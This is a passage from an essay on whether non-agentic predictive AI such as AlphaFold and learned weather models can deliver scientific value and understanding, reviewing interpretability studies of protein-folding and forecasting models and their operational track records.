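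Google DeepMind funded the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report. Hassabis and colleagues cite it as an independent analysis and repeat its findings on structures and clinical citations, but leave out the 2.5% figure and the funding. They also write that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research is about understanding disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson classify 9.4% of the papers citing AlphaFold 2 directly, and 14.8% of those citing it indirectly, as disease-related. The difference may come from how each defines disease research, but Google DeepMind doesn't give its definition.

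### Successors and drug discovery in 2026

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Non-commercial researchers can still use it through a free server, although the AlphaFold team no longer exists. Randolph reported in August 2026, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that some members had left and others had moved to different projects. CASP co-founder John Moult told her that the decision was "not surprising", since DeepMind had done what it set out to do. He added that other problems remain, such as predicting how a protein switches between several shapes as it works.

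EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predicted structures, and in September 2026 it added thousands of predicted complexes of viral proteins. AlphaFold also faces competition from ESMFold2, an open-source tool. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2's atlas greatly enlarges the known range of proteins.

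DeepMind has released other biological models in a similar form. Its AlphaGenome Atlas gives the predicted molecular effects of 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. Qubit's *Az emberi genom AI-atlaszával rukkolt elő a Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that the atlas doesn't replace laboratory experiments. AlphaProtein Novo goes further by designing enzymes that don't exist in nature. A user specifies the reaction, the model builds a protein around the atoms that have to carry it out, and AlphaFold 3 helps to check the design. Yeniçağ's *Google'dan devrim niteliğinde yapay zekâ* reports that one of these enzymes made 99 times as much of the wanted product as of a competing product. AlphaProtein Novo's output is a proposed design rather than a prediction, but people still set the task and decide what to make.

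The largest commercial investment in this work is in drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, described a new drug design engine in February 2026. The engine shows where a molecule fits on a protein and estimates how tightly it will bind, which helps chemists choose what to test. The company claims the engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest combinations of protein and drug molecule. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated these results.

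In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion, and cited positive preclinical results. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* notes that the company had not yet tested a medicine in humans. It also argues that the main obstacle in drug discovery is knowing which protein to target. Most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets, but the targets are the wrong ones. A better model of binding doesn't solve that problem. Researchers could check AlphaFold's predictions against known structures, but testing a drug takes years of trials in patients.

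### Does AlphaFold support the non-agency claim?

AlphaFold seems to be a clear example of a useful predictor that is not an agent. Biologists use it widely, and there is reasonable evidence that it has helped them. They didn't need an agent to run it or an explanation of how it worked. Its wide use is evidence against the view that a predictor has little value until it can act for itself.

Branwen, who worried about competitiveness, accepted that tools could be useful but argued that agents would eventually outcompete them. AlphaFold has hardly tested that argument, because the alternatives to it in 2020 were laboratory experiments and older prediction software, not agents. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's study also compares AlphaFold 2 with other scientific methods, so even a perfect causal estimate would show only that AlphaFold 2 beat those methods.

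Protein structure prediction was also an unusually suitable task. The input and output are easy to specify, experimenters had spent decades building an archive of correct answers, and CASP provided a fair test. According to Moult, DeepMind chose the problem because it would be clear whether they had succeeded. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson limit their conclusion to clearly defined bottleneck problems with existing data. Running a company, one of the jobs Hubinger hoped microscope AI might help with, has no comparable archive or agreed score.

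The archive also matters for Branwen's other argument, that agents learn more because they can choose what to try. AlphaFold did not need to act partly because people had already done the experiments. DeepMind then added to the archive's data by using an earlier version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences. Three-quarters of the final version's training examples came from those predictions and a quarter from the real structures. In a field without such records, somebody would first have to collect them, and an agent might do that faster.

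Another reason not to conclude too much from AlphaFold is that the developers who know it best evidently don't think it makes agents unnecessary. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that DeepMind is now also building systems around its language model, Gemini, to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of the scientific process. Isomorphic Labs says it combines its predictive models with "powerful proprietary agents", though it doesn't explain how much those agents decide. Neither company has given up on predictors, and an agent can use one as a tool.

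AlphaFold's most important limitation as an example of microscope AI is that its value came from its outputs. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson write that "this type of AI does not generate new scientific knowledge", and credit it with directing researchers towards new questions. Researchers have since looked inside protein models, but AlphaFold was useful before they had learned much from doing so.

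AlphaFold is therefore an answer to one part of Hubinger's 2020 doubt about performance, because it shows that giving up agents doesn't have to mean giving up most of the economic or scientific value of advanced AI. Where people mainly want an answer, a predictor can be enough, even at a scale that would overwhelm human decision-makers. DeepMind predicted over 200 million structures, but biologists need to study only the ones that interest them. The example doesn't extend to jobs that consist of acting, such as driving a lorry, or to decisions that are too numerous for people to make themselves.

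It also doesn't address Hubinger's question about how far human understanding could replace agents, or his separate doubt about how much work it would take to extract that understanding. Drug discovery would be a good place to test both. If the main obstacle is that nobody knows which proteins cause a disease, reading the answer out of a predictive model would be more valuable than getting another protein structure.

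## What researchers have read out of protein models

Biologists found AlphaFold useful without reading its internals, but the internals may still be worth reading. AlphaFold accurately predicts the structures of many proteins that have no close relative among known structures, which it could not do by looking up memorised answers. If its weights contain general rules of folding that nobody has written down, extracting them would be a clear success for microscope AI.

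### Physics or family resemblance

In a cell, a protein folds without any information about related sequences, because some arrangements of its atoms have lower energy than others. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold had learned some of this physics in the form of an approximate energy function, which scores how well an arrangement suits a given sequence. They proposed that AlphaFold needed related sequences mainly to find the right region of arrangements to search. To test this, they withheld the related sequences and supplied candidate structures of varying quality. Ranking the candidates by AlphaFold's outputs gave state-of-the-art accuracy.

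That is evidence about what the network contains, but the researchers got it by running the network. Nobody wrote down the energy function. A written version would have been a full explanation, because people could then have scored structures without AlphaFold.

Later work suggests that AlphaFold also depends heavily on the related sequences. In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) studied OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold 2. They disabled one type of component at a time in all 48 blocks and measured how much worse the predictions became for 154 proteins, using the TM-score, which compares two structures on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenFold still predicted many proteins well when the only attention step left was one that works on the table of related sequences. The median loss in TM-score was 0.089. Hayes and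 Krishnan conclude that OpenFold relies heavily on evolutionary relationships.

Evolutionary information was not enough by itself, though. The network kept its other components in that experiment, and removing either of two sets of ordinary feedforward layers lowered the score by a median of 0.765 or 0.829, nearly all of it. The result is also compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's account, in which related sequences play a large part in the search.

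The table of related sequences is an input, so the information it contains about a particular protein is not stored in the model's weights. This affects how much there is to extract from them. The weights may mostly contain a very good method for interpreting such tables, and biologists already knew the main principle, that positions which change together tend to touch.

### Weakening AlphaFold to see what breaks

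AlphaFold 2 learned to predict one static structure per protein, but real proteins move and unfold. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, asked whether its weights also contain information about that. The method is to damage the network in a controlled way. For the first *d* of the 48 blocks, Mehta replaces each array of weights *W* with

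*W*′ = *λ* *G*σ(*W*)

Here *G*σ blends each weight slightly with its neighbours, and *λ* shrinks all of them. In the main experiments *λ* is 0.75, and shrinking accounts for over 99% of the change. In effect, Mehta reduces the weights in the first *d* blocks by a quarter and looks at the structures the network then produces.

The main test case was ubiquitin, a small protein whose unfolding experimenters have studied for decades. Weakening up to 20 blocks made almost no difference to the predicted structure, except that it oddly collapsed when exactly three were weakened. Beyond about 22 blocks, the structure began to break apart. Mehta divided the contacts between ubiquitin's amino acids into three groups taken from the folding literature and recorded which group broke first. Of 192 combinations of shrinking and blending, 84 were informative, meaning that all three groups broke, but not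 all at the same time. The group that is least stable in experiments broke first in all 84. The most stable group outlasted both others in 67 and tied for last in the remaining 17.

Random changes of the same overall size produced broken chains in 80% of runs, compared with 18% for the controlled damage, and the breaks were far worse. This suggests that not just any damage would reveal the order. With mild weakening, the amino acids whose predicted positions varied most also tended to move most in physical simulations. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.89, and remained between 0.66 and 0.79 after Mehta allowed for how deeply each amino acid is buried. But the predicted movements were about 18 times too small.

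This is a rediscovery, since Mehta checked the order against one that experimenters had already established, but it is interesting because nobody trained AlphaFold to predict it. The evidence on unfolding order comes only from ubiquitin, which is very common in the training data, as are its close relatives. Mehta also had to give AlphaFold far fewer related sequences than usual for the damage to have a measurable effect, and does not rule out that the network's predictions simply get worse gradually as it is damaged.

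KaiB was a harder test. This bacterial clock protein switches between two quite different folds, and AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of them. Weakening the weights might have brought out the other fold if they also encoded it, but the predicted protein lost its folded structure instead. Among 71,775 structures from five separately trained versions of AlphaFold, 31 passed the nominal similarity threshold for the missing fold, but none of those really resembled it. Mehta connects this with earlier work by Chakravarty, Porter and colleagues, who attributed AlphaFold's successes on fold-switching proteins to memorised structures.

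Mehta's third protein was alpha-synuclein, which is involved in Parkinson's disease and has no single stable shape. The five versions of AlphaFold produced five different collections of shapes for it. Mehta predicts that future experiments will find that the real protein's compactness and the distance between its ends fall in the region where all five collections overlap.

This hypothesis could become a new finding, but confirming it would be only weak evidence in AlphaFold's favor. Physical simulations already cover the same region, so a biologist who trusted them would expect the same result. The prediction also applies only to experiments with "sufficient sampling", so a failure could be blamed on too little sampling.

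### How a hairpin forms inside the network

Mehta's method changes the whole network and examines the output. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, instead intervened on specific activations in OpenFold, ESMFold and Boltz-1. ESMFold needs no table of related sequences because it starts from the activations of ESM-2, a language model trained to fill in missing amino acids. Boltz-1 is an open model with an architecture like AlphaFold 3's. All three have a trunk, a long series of blocks that update one representation for each amino acid and another for each pair.

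Lu and colleagues wanted to know where the trunk settles whether a stretch of protein becomes a helix or a hairpin, in which the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side. Their main technique, activation patching, works like this:

1. Run a protein that contains a hairpin through the model and save the activations for that stretch.
2. Run a protein that has a helical stretch instead, and overwrite that stretch's activations with the saved ones.
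3. Check whether the second protein's predicted structure now has a hairpin there.

They did this about 10,000 times, in both directions. Replacing both representations in all 48 blocks transferred the shape in about 40% of cases. They used those cases to find which blocks mattered. Patching the single-amino-acid representation worked only in roughly the first eight blocks. Patching the pair representation started working around block 25 and was most effective near block 35.

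They then looked for what the early blocks pass on, and concentrated on electric charge. They averaged the activations of positively charged amino acids, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and used the difference as a "charge direction":

*v* = (*s̄*₊ − *s̄*₋) / ‖*s̄*₊ − *s̄*₋‖

Adding *v* to the activations on one side of a helical region and subtracting it on the other imitates opposite charges, which attract. This turned helices into hairpins in all three models. In a check on ESMFold, researchers gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge, and the predicted strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart. In the late blocks, a simple probe recovered the distance between two amino acids from the pair representation with an *R*² of about 0.9. Changing that distance signal also produced hairpins.

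These experiments show more than a probe alone could, because changing the property changed the prediction in the expected direction. The three models were also similar enough internally that activations from one could be used in another. After a linear conversion, pair activations from OpenFold induced hairpins in ESMFold about 15% of the time, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own activations.

Even so, the experiments rediscovered something biochemists already knew about proteins, which is that opposite charges on facing strands help to stabilise hairpins. Lu and colleagues cite a 2003 paper on it. The new contribution is evidence that these networks use the rule, and where they use it.

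The patched structures also don't give biologists a protein to make. The models had low confidence in them, and when Lu and colleagues searched for amino acid sequences that would fold into them, they found none. They suggest that steering the charge direction might have a more practical use, which is to help a model predict how proteins change shape. An influenza protein, for example, changes shape when its surroundings become more acidic and some of its amino acids gain charge. This use is only a proposal so far, but it could lead to a new finding.

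### One feature, from activation to test

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to finding unfamiliar biology than patching and steering, because they don't require the researcher to choose what to look for first. Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM introduced a widely copied procedure for proteins. They trained autoencoders on ESM-2, compared the features with known biological annotations, and had a language model suggest names for the features. They also proposed that an active feature could point to a missing annotation in a protein database.

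In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to ESMFold's trunk. One of their features detects disulfide bonds, which help hold the protein together by linking pairs of cysteines (a type of amino acid) that may be far apart in the chain.

Suppose a protein has cysteines at positions 14, 37, 62 and 98, and a bond joins the ones at 14 and 98. At a given block, ESMFold represents each position as 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 features, of which at most 16 are active. A feature that is active at all four cysteines probably just marks cysteine, while one that is active only at 14 and 98 carries information about the bond.

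A language model gives each feature a short label, using the places where the feature is most active across many proteins and details of their surroundings, such as whether the amino acid is buried or takes part in a disulfide bond. It also outputs a yes-or-no answer on whether the feature marks only a type of amino acid. Liu and colleagues checked these answers against figures withheld from the model, including how often a feature's strongest sites shared the same amino acid, and found good but not perfect agreement. On proteins with known annotations, the disulfide feature was concentrated on the bonded pairs.

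They then ran it on 201 proteins that had no functional-site labels. It flagged 1,121 cysteines as bonded, and 594 of them (53%) had a partner within 6.5 ångströms in the predicted structure. That limit is fairly generous, since the measured atoms are usually about 4 ångströms apart in a real disulfide bond.

The 53% is hard to judge without the figure for cysteines that the feature did not flag. A more serious problem is that the structures are themselves predictions, so the comparison tests only whether the feature agrees with a model's output. Anyone could also have found the 594 by looking at the predicted structures. The other 527 would be more interesting if the bonds were real, because the predicted structures don't show them. The feature corresponds to a kind of bond that chemists already knew about, and the particular bonds it suggests are still hypotheses. A chemist could test them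 by identifying which cysteines are linked in the actual protein, or by replacing a flagged cysteine and measuring whether the protein becomes less stable.

Liu and colleagues also measured what the trunk adds to the activations it receives from ESM-2. They trained probes on ESM-2's activations alone, then on those activations plus the trunk's features. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

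| What the probe has to predict | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two amino acids touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether two paired strands run the same way | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether an amino acid binds metal | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Whether it belongs to an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether it is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 |

ESMFold's trunk adds a lot of information about how amino acids are arranged relative to one another and almost none about individual amino acids. This finding helps people understand ESMFold and suggests where to look for knowledge about geometry, but it only describes how the model's computation is divided among its parts.

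### When the answer key is what people already know

Liu and colleagues also used attribution to trace which features influence which others, and judged about 73% of the links to be supported by known biochemistry. For example, a leucine feature contributes to a feature for contacts between distant parts of the chain, which makes sense because leucine tends to be buried in the protein's core, where distant parts of the chain meet. They rejected a link from a feature for glycine and histidine to one for disulfide bonds, because neither amino acid can form such a bond.

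That rejection is probably right. But the scoring has a drawback for finding new biology, because a link that reflected a real but unknown effect would count as a failure, along with the model's mistakes and the language model's bad labels. Interventions can help exclude some bad links. Liu and colleagues found that disabling a source feature changed its target 1.42 times as much as a matched control did.

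Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, ran into a related problem with Boltz-2, an open model that predicts how proteins bind small molecules and how tightly. They designed an autoencoder whose features have to reconstruct both of the trunk's representations. If **h**ᵢ lists the features active at position *i*, the reconstruction for the pair *i*, *j* is

**ẑ**ᵢⱼ = **D**ʳᵒʷ**h**ᵢ + **D**ᶜᵒˡ**h**ⱼ + **b**

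This gives one list of features per position instead of a separate list for every pair. Migliorini and colleagues then compared the features with UniProt, a public database of protein annotations. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a feature finds most of the true sites and raises few false alarms. One feature scored 0.93 for the active sites of proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins. At one of the two layers they studied, 29.1% of the annotated concepts had a feature that scored at least 0.5 when scored by individual position.

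Knowing why some molecules bind tightly would be more useful for drug discovery. Migliorini and colleagues used 291 of 16,384 features to account for about half the variation in the binding affinities that Boltz-2 predicts (*R*² = 0.528). The features therefore help to explain Boltz-2's predictions, which may be wrong for a particular drug. Most of the features that mattered most were active on the small molecules. These features are the best candidates for new knowledge about binding, but Migliorini and colleagues could not name them because the small molecules had few annotations.

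A feature with a convincing name does not necessarily do what the name suggests. Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, studied a small model that generates antibody sequences. They found features that closely matched the loops antibodies use to bind their targets, and the gene segments that encode parts of antibodies. But turning up a closely matching feature did not reliably produce more of the matching property. Another type of autoencoder, which orders its features from general to specific, was better for steering, but its features were harder to interpret. This trade-off is a problem for microscope AI because people need features that they can understand and that also do what their names suggest.

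Some researchers want control more than understanding. In *FoldSAE*, Szymczak, Zarzecki and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on RFdiffusion, which designs new protein backbones by gradually removing noise from a random starting structure. They found features that predict helices, strands and exposure to water, and scaled them up or down during the design process. Turning up the helix features steadily increased the share of helix, until strong settings made the designs collapse. This could help someone who wants a mostly helical protein. But Szymczak and colleagues tested the designs only by computer, and their work gives people a better way to operate RFdiffusion but no new knowledge about helices.

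### Binding sites that should no longer bind

All this work assumes that what the models have learned is accurate enough to be worth extracting. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested that assumption in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025). Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and the Boltz models, predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it.

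Researchers used CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, as one test case. They replaced the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In a harsher version, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the site. The tested models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, still tended to put ATP in its original site, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

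A plausible explanation is that the rest of the protein still looked like an ATP-binding enzyme, and the models had seen many of those. If so, an accurate reading of their internals would yield something like "proteins of this family hold ATP here". That rule is true of natural proteins and often useful, but it doesn't describe the forces involved, and it fails when somebody changes the pocket. Drug designers care about such changes because a mutation in a binding site can make a tumour or virus resistant.

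These tests mean that people can't assume a rule extracted from one of these models holds outside the range of natural proteins. KaiB suggests a similar limit, because the missing fold is real but researchers did not recover it from the weights. The tests are consistent with Lu and colleagues' results on charge, since a network can use charge to shape a hairpin and still follow a familiar pattern over charge when placing a small molecule. The tests also don't show that the models have learned no physics, because proteins with a whole pocket replaced are far from anything in the training data.

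### What a biologist can now do without the model

This work would pass a demanding test if it let a person predict any part of a structure, or design a better experiment, without running the model. It does not seem to have made such prediction possible. The rules that researchers have recovered, such as that opposite charges attract across a hairpin and that buried amino acids meet in the core, were in the literature before the networks existed. None of the studies gives a formula for predicting even a small piece of structure from a sequence. Nor did anyone test whether learning the extracted rules helped biologists tell hairpins from helices.

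The case is slightly better for experiments. A laboratory could use the cysteines that Liu and colleagues flagged to decide which bonds to look for, or measure alpha-synuclein with Mehta's prediction in mind. Someone had to run a model to produce these hypotheses, but the experimenter would not have to run it again. It is unknown whether the hypotheses would improve experiments, because none of the studies reports a laboratory test of anything read out of a model.

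The field is young, and most of these papers set out to validate methods. Rediscovering what is already known is a sensible first test of a new tool. Lu and colleagues say they have "laid a foundation for future discovery", and they point to mathematics and medicine, where interpreting models has already produced new results. The methods have also improved. In 2022, the argument that AlphaFold had learned physics was based on how well it ranked structures. By 2026, researchers could change a charge signal inside three different models and predict what would happen to a hairpin.

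The reply explains why there are so few new findings, but it is not a substitute for them. This work is fairly strong evidence that researchers can extract known biology from protein models, but very little evidence that they can extract anything new. Checking more features against existing annotations won't change that, because a feature that matches no annotation could be a discovery, an error in the model or an artifact of the autoencoder, and only an experiment on the protein can show which.

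## Weather forecasting models in daily operation

AlphaFold could be a special case, because biologists can spend months checking a predicted structure before anything important depends on it. Weather forecasters have only a few hours to check a forecast that may lead people to leave their homes.

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them, in many small time steps. A learned model has no such equations. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts how much it will change over the next six hours. If *X*ₜ is the current state and *Y* is the predicted change, the forecast is

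*X*ₜ₊₆ = *X*ₜ + *Y*

DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. To forecast ten days ahead, GraphCast makes 40 predictions in sequence, using each as input for the next. Unlike an agent, it does not choose an action at any step.

### A learned model beside a physics model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the world's leading physics-based models. In February 2025 it put a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation beside it. According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS beats the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. It also uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

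An ensemble version followed in July 2025. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts, so forecasters can see the range of likely outcomes. ECMWF again reports gains of up to 20%, this time including surface temperature, though the ensemble runs at a lower resolution. It is over ten times faster than the physics-based system.

These are the centre's own figures, and "up to" describes the best case. The energy saving covers only the forecast itself. ECMWF acknowledges that the ensemble still needs a physics-based system to turn the latest observations into a starting point. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *ECMWF Newsletter #183*, write that the vast majority of learned systems depend on ERA5 and the centre's physics-based analyses for both training and starting conditions. Learned models have therefore taken over part of the forecasting calculation, but forecasters still need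 physics-based systems.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

The best independent figures come from the US National Hurricane Center, which scores its own forecasts and the models its forecasters consult. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted positions in the 2025 season with the tracks that analysts settled on after each storm. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

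| | Google DeepMind | Official forecast | US physics model | ECMWF physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day ahead | 26.4 | 31.1 | 46.0 | 37.8 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 128.6 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 362.3 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.5 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 159.1 | 136.1 |

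Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the center also measures skill, which is the percentage improvement over a simple baseline. With *e*_b for the baseline's error and *e*_f for the forecast's,

skill = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved. Its error three days ahead in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles. Relative to that error, DeepMind's model had a skill of 77%, the official forecast 72% and the US physics model 56%.

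The samples are small. The three-day Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts, many for the same few storms, and exclude the season's first two storms because DeepMind's model was not yet available. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), using figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, reports that the model kept its lead the next year. It had the lowest track errors of any public model up to 6 September 2026 and also beat the official forecast. The center will publish its own verification after the season.

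Human forecasters write the official forecast after consulting many models, and 2025 was the first season in which those included AI models in real time. Their position looks a little like that of human players in advanced chess, who Branwen argued eventually made the programs' choices worse. Three days ahead, the forecasters would have done better on average by copying DeepMind's forecast of a storm's track. On intensity, meaning a storm's maximum wind speed, the official Atlantic forecast beat every model at 12 and 96 hours, and from 2023 to 2025 forecasters caught more cases of rapid strengthening than the real-time models did. Forecasters were also new to the AI models, and some of the models' output did not always arrive on time, so one season isn't enough to tell whether the human contribution will last.

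### Where learned models do worse

A model can forecast a hurricane's track well and its intensity poorly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS predicted the tracks of the 2025 hurricanes better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but showed no skill in predicting intensity. Machine learning itself may not be the cause, because Cangialosi and colleagues found little or no intensity skill in the physics-based model either. DeepMind's model did much better on intensity, with an average error of 14.6 knots three days ahead in the Atlantic, the same as the official forecast's.

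Learned models also tend to produce forecasts that are too smooth, which the squared error, a common training objective, encourages. Suppose a front is equally likely to bring a wind of 10 or 30 metres per second. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 100 either way, while a forecast of 30 has an error of 0 or 400, which averages 200. Training therefore favours a forecast of 20, even though the wind will be either 10 or 30.

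Record-breaking weather is a further problem because the training data contain nothing as extreme. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues reported in 2025 that physics-based models outperform AI models on record-breaking extremes. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) cites that work as a reason to find out what learned models encode. There is more reason to trust a model's forecast of an unprecedented storm if the model has learned the laws of motion than if it has learned only which patterns tend to follow which.

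### What researchers have found inside

Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models find patterns in historical records "that a person could not extract on their own". If he is right, these models contain the kind of knowledge that microscope AI is supposed to recover.

GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points around the globe, using 512 numbers per point at each layer. MacMillan and Ouellette trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the numbers at the eighth of its 16 layers as 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at any point. They found features for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of very moist air) and the daily heating of deserts. Two others tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, even though GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that it infers the ice from other variables, but they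 show only a correlation, and anything that follows the seasons will correlate with sea ice to some degree. A GraphCast with random weights also produced daily and seasonal features, though they corresponded less well to atmospheric phenomena.

They then tested the cyclone feature by changing it. While GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida, they scaled the feature's activation up or down at every six-hour step. Turning it up produced a stronger hurricane and turning it down a weaker one, on roughly the same path, although the largest increase produced a runaway storm that could not exist. With moderate changes, wind and pressure around the eye still satisfied a balance that meteorologists expect of real hurricanes:

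*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the eye, *v* the speed of the wind around it, *g* gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward pressure force balances the outward forces on the circling air. The feature therefore affects the forecast in a physically sensible way. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that later layers might have repaired the damage, in which case the balance would be weaker evidence about the feature itself.

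Such features are difficult to treat as a catalogue of GraphCast's knowledge because they change when someone retrains the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts. The best match for cyclone position had an F1 score, a measure of overlap, that ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. The general arrangement did recur, with several features carrying information about each property of a cyclone and a few carrying information about both its position and its pressure pattern. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours ahead better than its current position. Liu, Li and colleagues note that their results show correspondence, and not whether GraphCast uses these features.

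In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) gave each feature of an autoencoder its own adjustable response curve and applied the autoencoder to SONNY, a smaller weather model. Without climate labels, the autoencoder produced one feature that peaked over western Europe during the record heat of June 2019 and another that followed typhoons in the western Pacific. Meteorologists already knew about both phenomena.

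Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, skipped features altogether and turned the intermediate layers back into weather maps. For each layer they trained a simple conversion,

*X*_F = *W*ᵢ*X*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ

which puts the state *X*ᵢ after layer *i* into the form that the model's final stage expects. They did this for GraphCast and two other models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. All three correct the large-scale pattern first and add finer detail later. In GraphCast, the first and last stages alone, with all 16 layers skipped, cut the error for most variables to between 30% and 70% of what one gets by assuming that the weather stays the same.

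Beylich and colleagues list three things that such models might have learned: how to interpolate between past situations, the known equations in some implicit form, or a new representation of physics that could teach people about the atmosphere. The similarity of three quite different models suggests that they have learned something in common, but it doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. There is reason to expect that they learned a good deal of the known equations, because a physics-based model helped to produce ERA5, GraphCast's training data. Part of what researchers extract from GraphCast may therefore be equations that meteorologists put into that data.

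None of these studies taught meteorologists anything new about the atmosphere. On the grades used for the orchard, their results are rediscoveries and findings about how the models work. MacMillan and Ouellette mention new physical pathways only as a possibility. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather. The studies also did not examine AIFS or DeepMind's hurricane model, the ones with the operational record.

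### Experimenting on the outputs

Researchers can also learn from a weather model without examining its internals. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave the learned model Pangu-Weather artificial disturbances and observed what happened.

They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, *x̄*. Pangu-Weather would normally change this state from one step to the next, so they subtracted that change each time. If *N* is one step of the model and *f* is a steady push from outside, each new state is

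*x*ₜ₊₁ = *N*(*x*ₜ) − [*N*(*x̄*) − *x̄*] + *f*

With no push and no disturbance, the average atmosphere stays as it is. Anything that develops must come from what the researchers added.

In the first experiment, they warmed the air over part of the tropics by a tenth of a degree a day. Over 20 days, waves spread from there into both hemispheres, much as theory predicts. In the second, a trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific grew into realistic storms with fronts.

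The third was harder, because it began with a state that real weather rarely produces. They created an area of low pressure about five kilometres up in completely still air. After an hour, wind blew towards the low at about 5 metres per second. It then turned steadily clockwise, and by six hours it blew almost parallel to the pressure contours, as it should on a rotating planet.

The last experiment concerned hurricanes. Areas of low pressure in the Atlantic grew rapidly if they began more than about 5 hectopascals below the surrounding pressure (normal pressure is about 1,013), and weaker ones did not intensify. When Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour, a storm that had previously grown rapidly died away.

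In tests of Pangu-Weather, the effects of each local disturbance spread outwards at believable speeds. The researchers had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it. The result is fairly good evidence that the model has learned some real constraints on how air moves, although the researchers judged the agreement mostly by eye and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

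Meteorologists already knew the right outcomes, so these experiments tested Pangu-Weather rather than the atmosphere. But Hakim and Masanam propose using learned models to test many ideas quickly, then testing the promising ones in slower physics-based models. For example, a meteorologist could simulate the same hurricane at fifty humidity levels to look for how dry the air must be to stop it, then check any threshold against a physics-based model or observations.

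The division into two claims can hide this route. Its purpose is understanding, like a microscope's, but it works entirely through the model's outputs. It could supply some of the "enhanced human understanding" that Hubinger asked about even if the extraction claim were false.

This kind of experiment has two weaknesses. The model may respond wrongly to artificial conditions, as the protein models did when they kept placing ATP in binding sites that should no longer have held it. The experiment also shows what happens but not why. Pangu-Weather's dry storm decays, but the explanation, that condensing vapour releases the heat that drives a hurricane, comes from physics that people worked out long before.

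### Urgent decisions without an explanation

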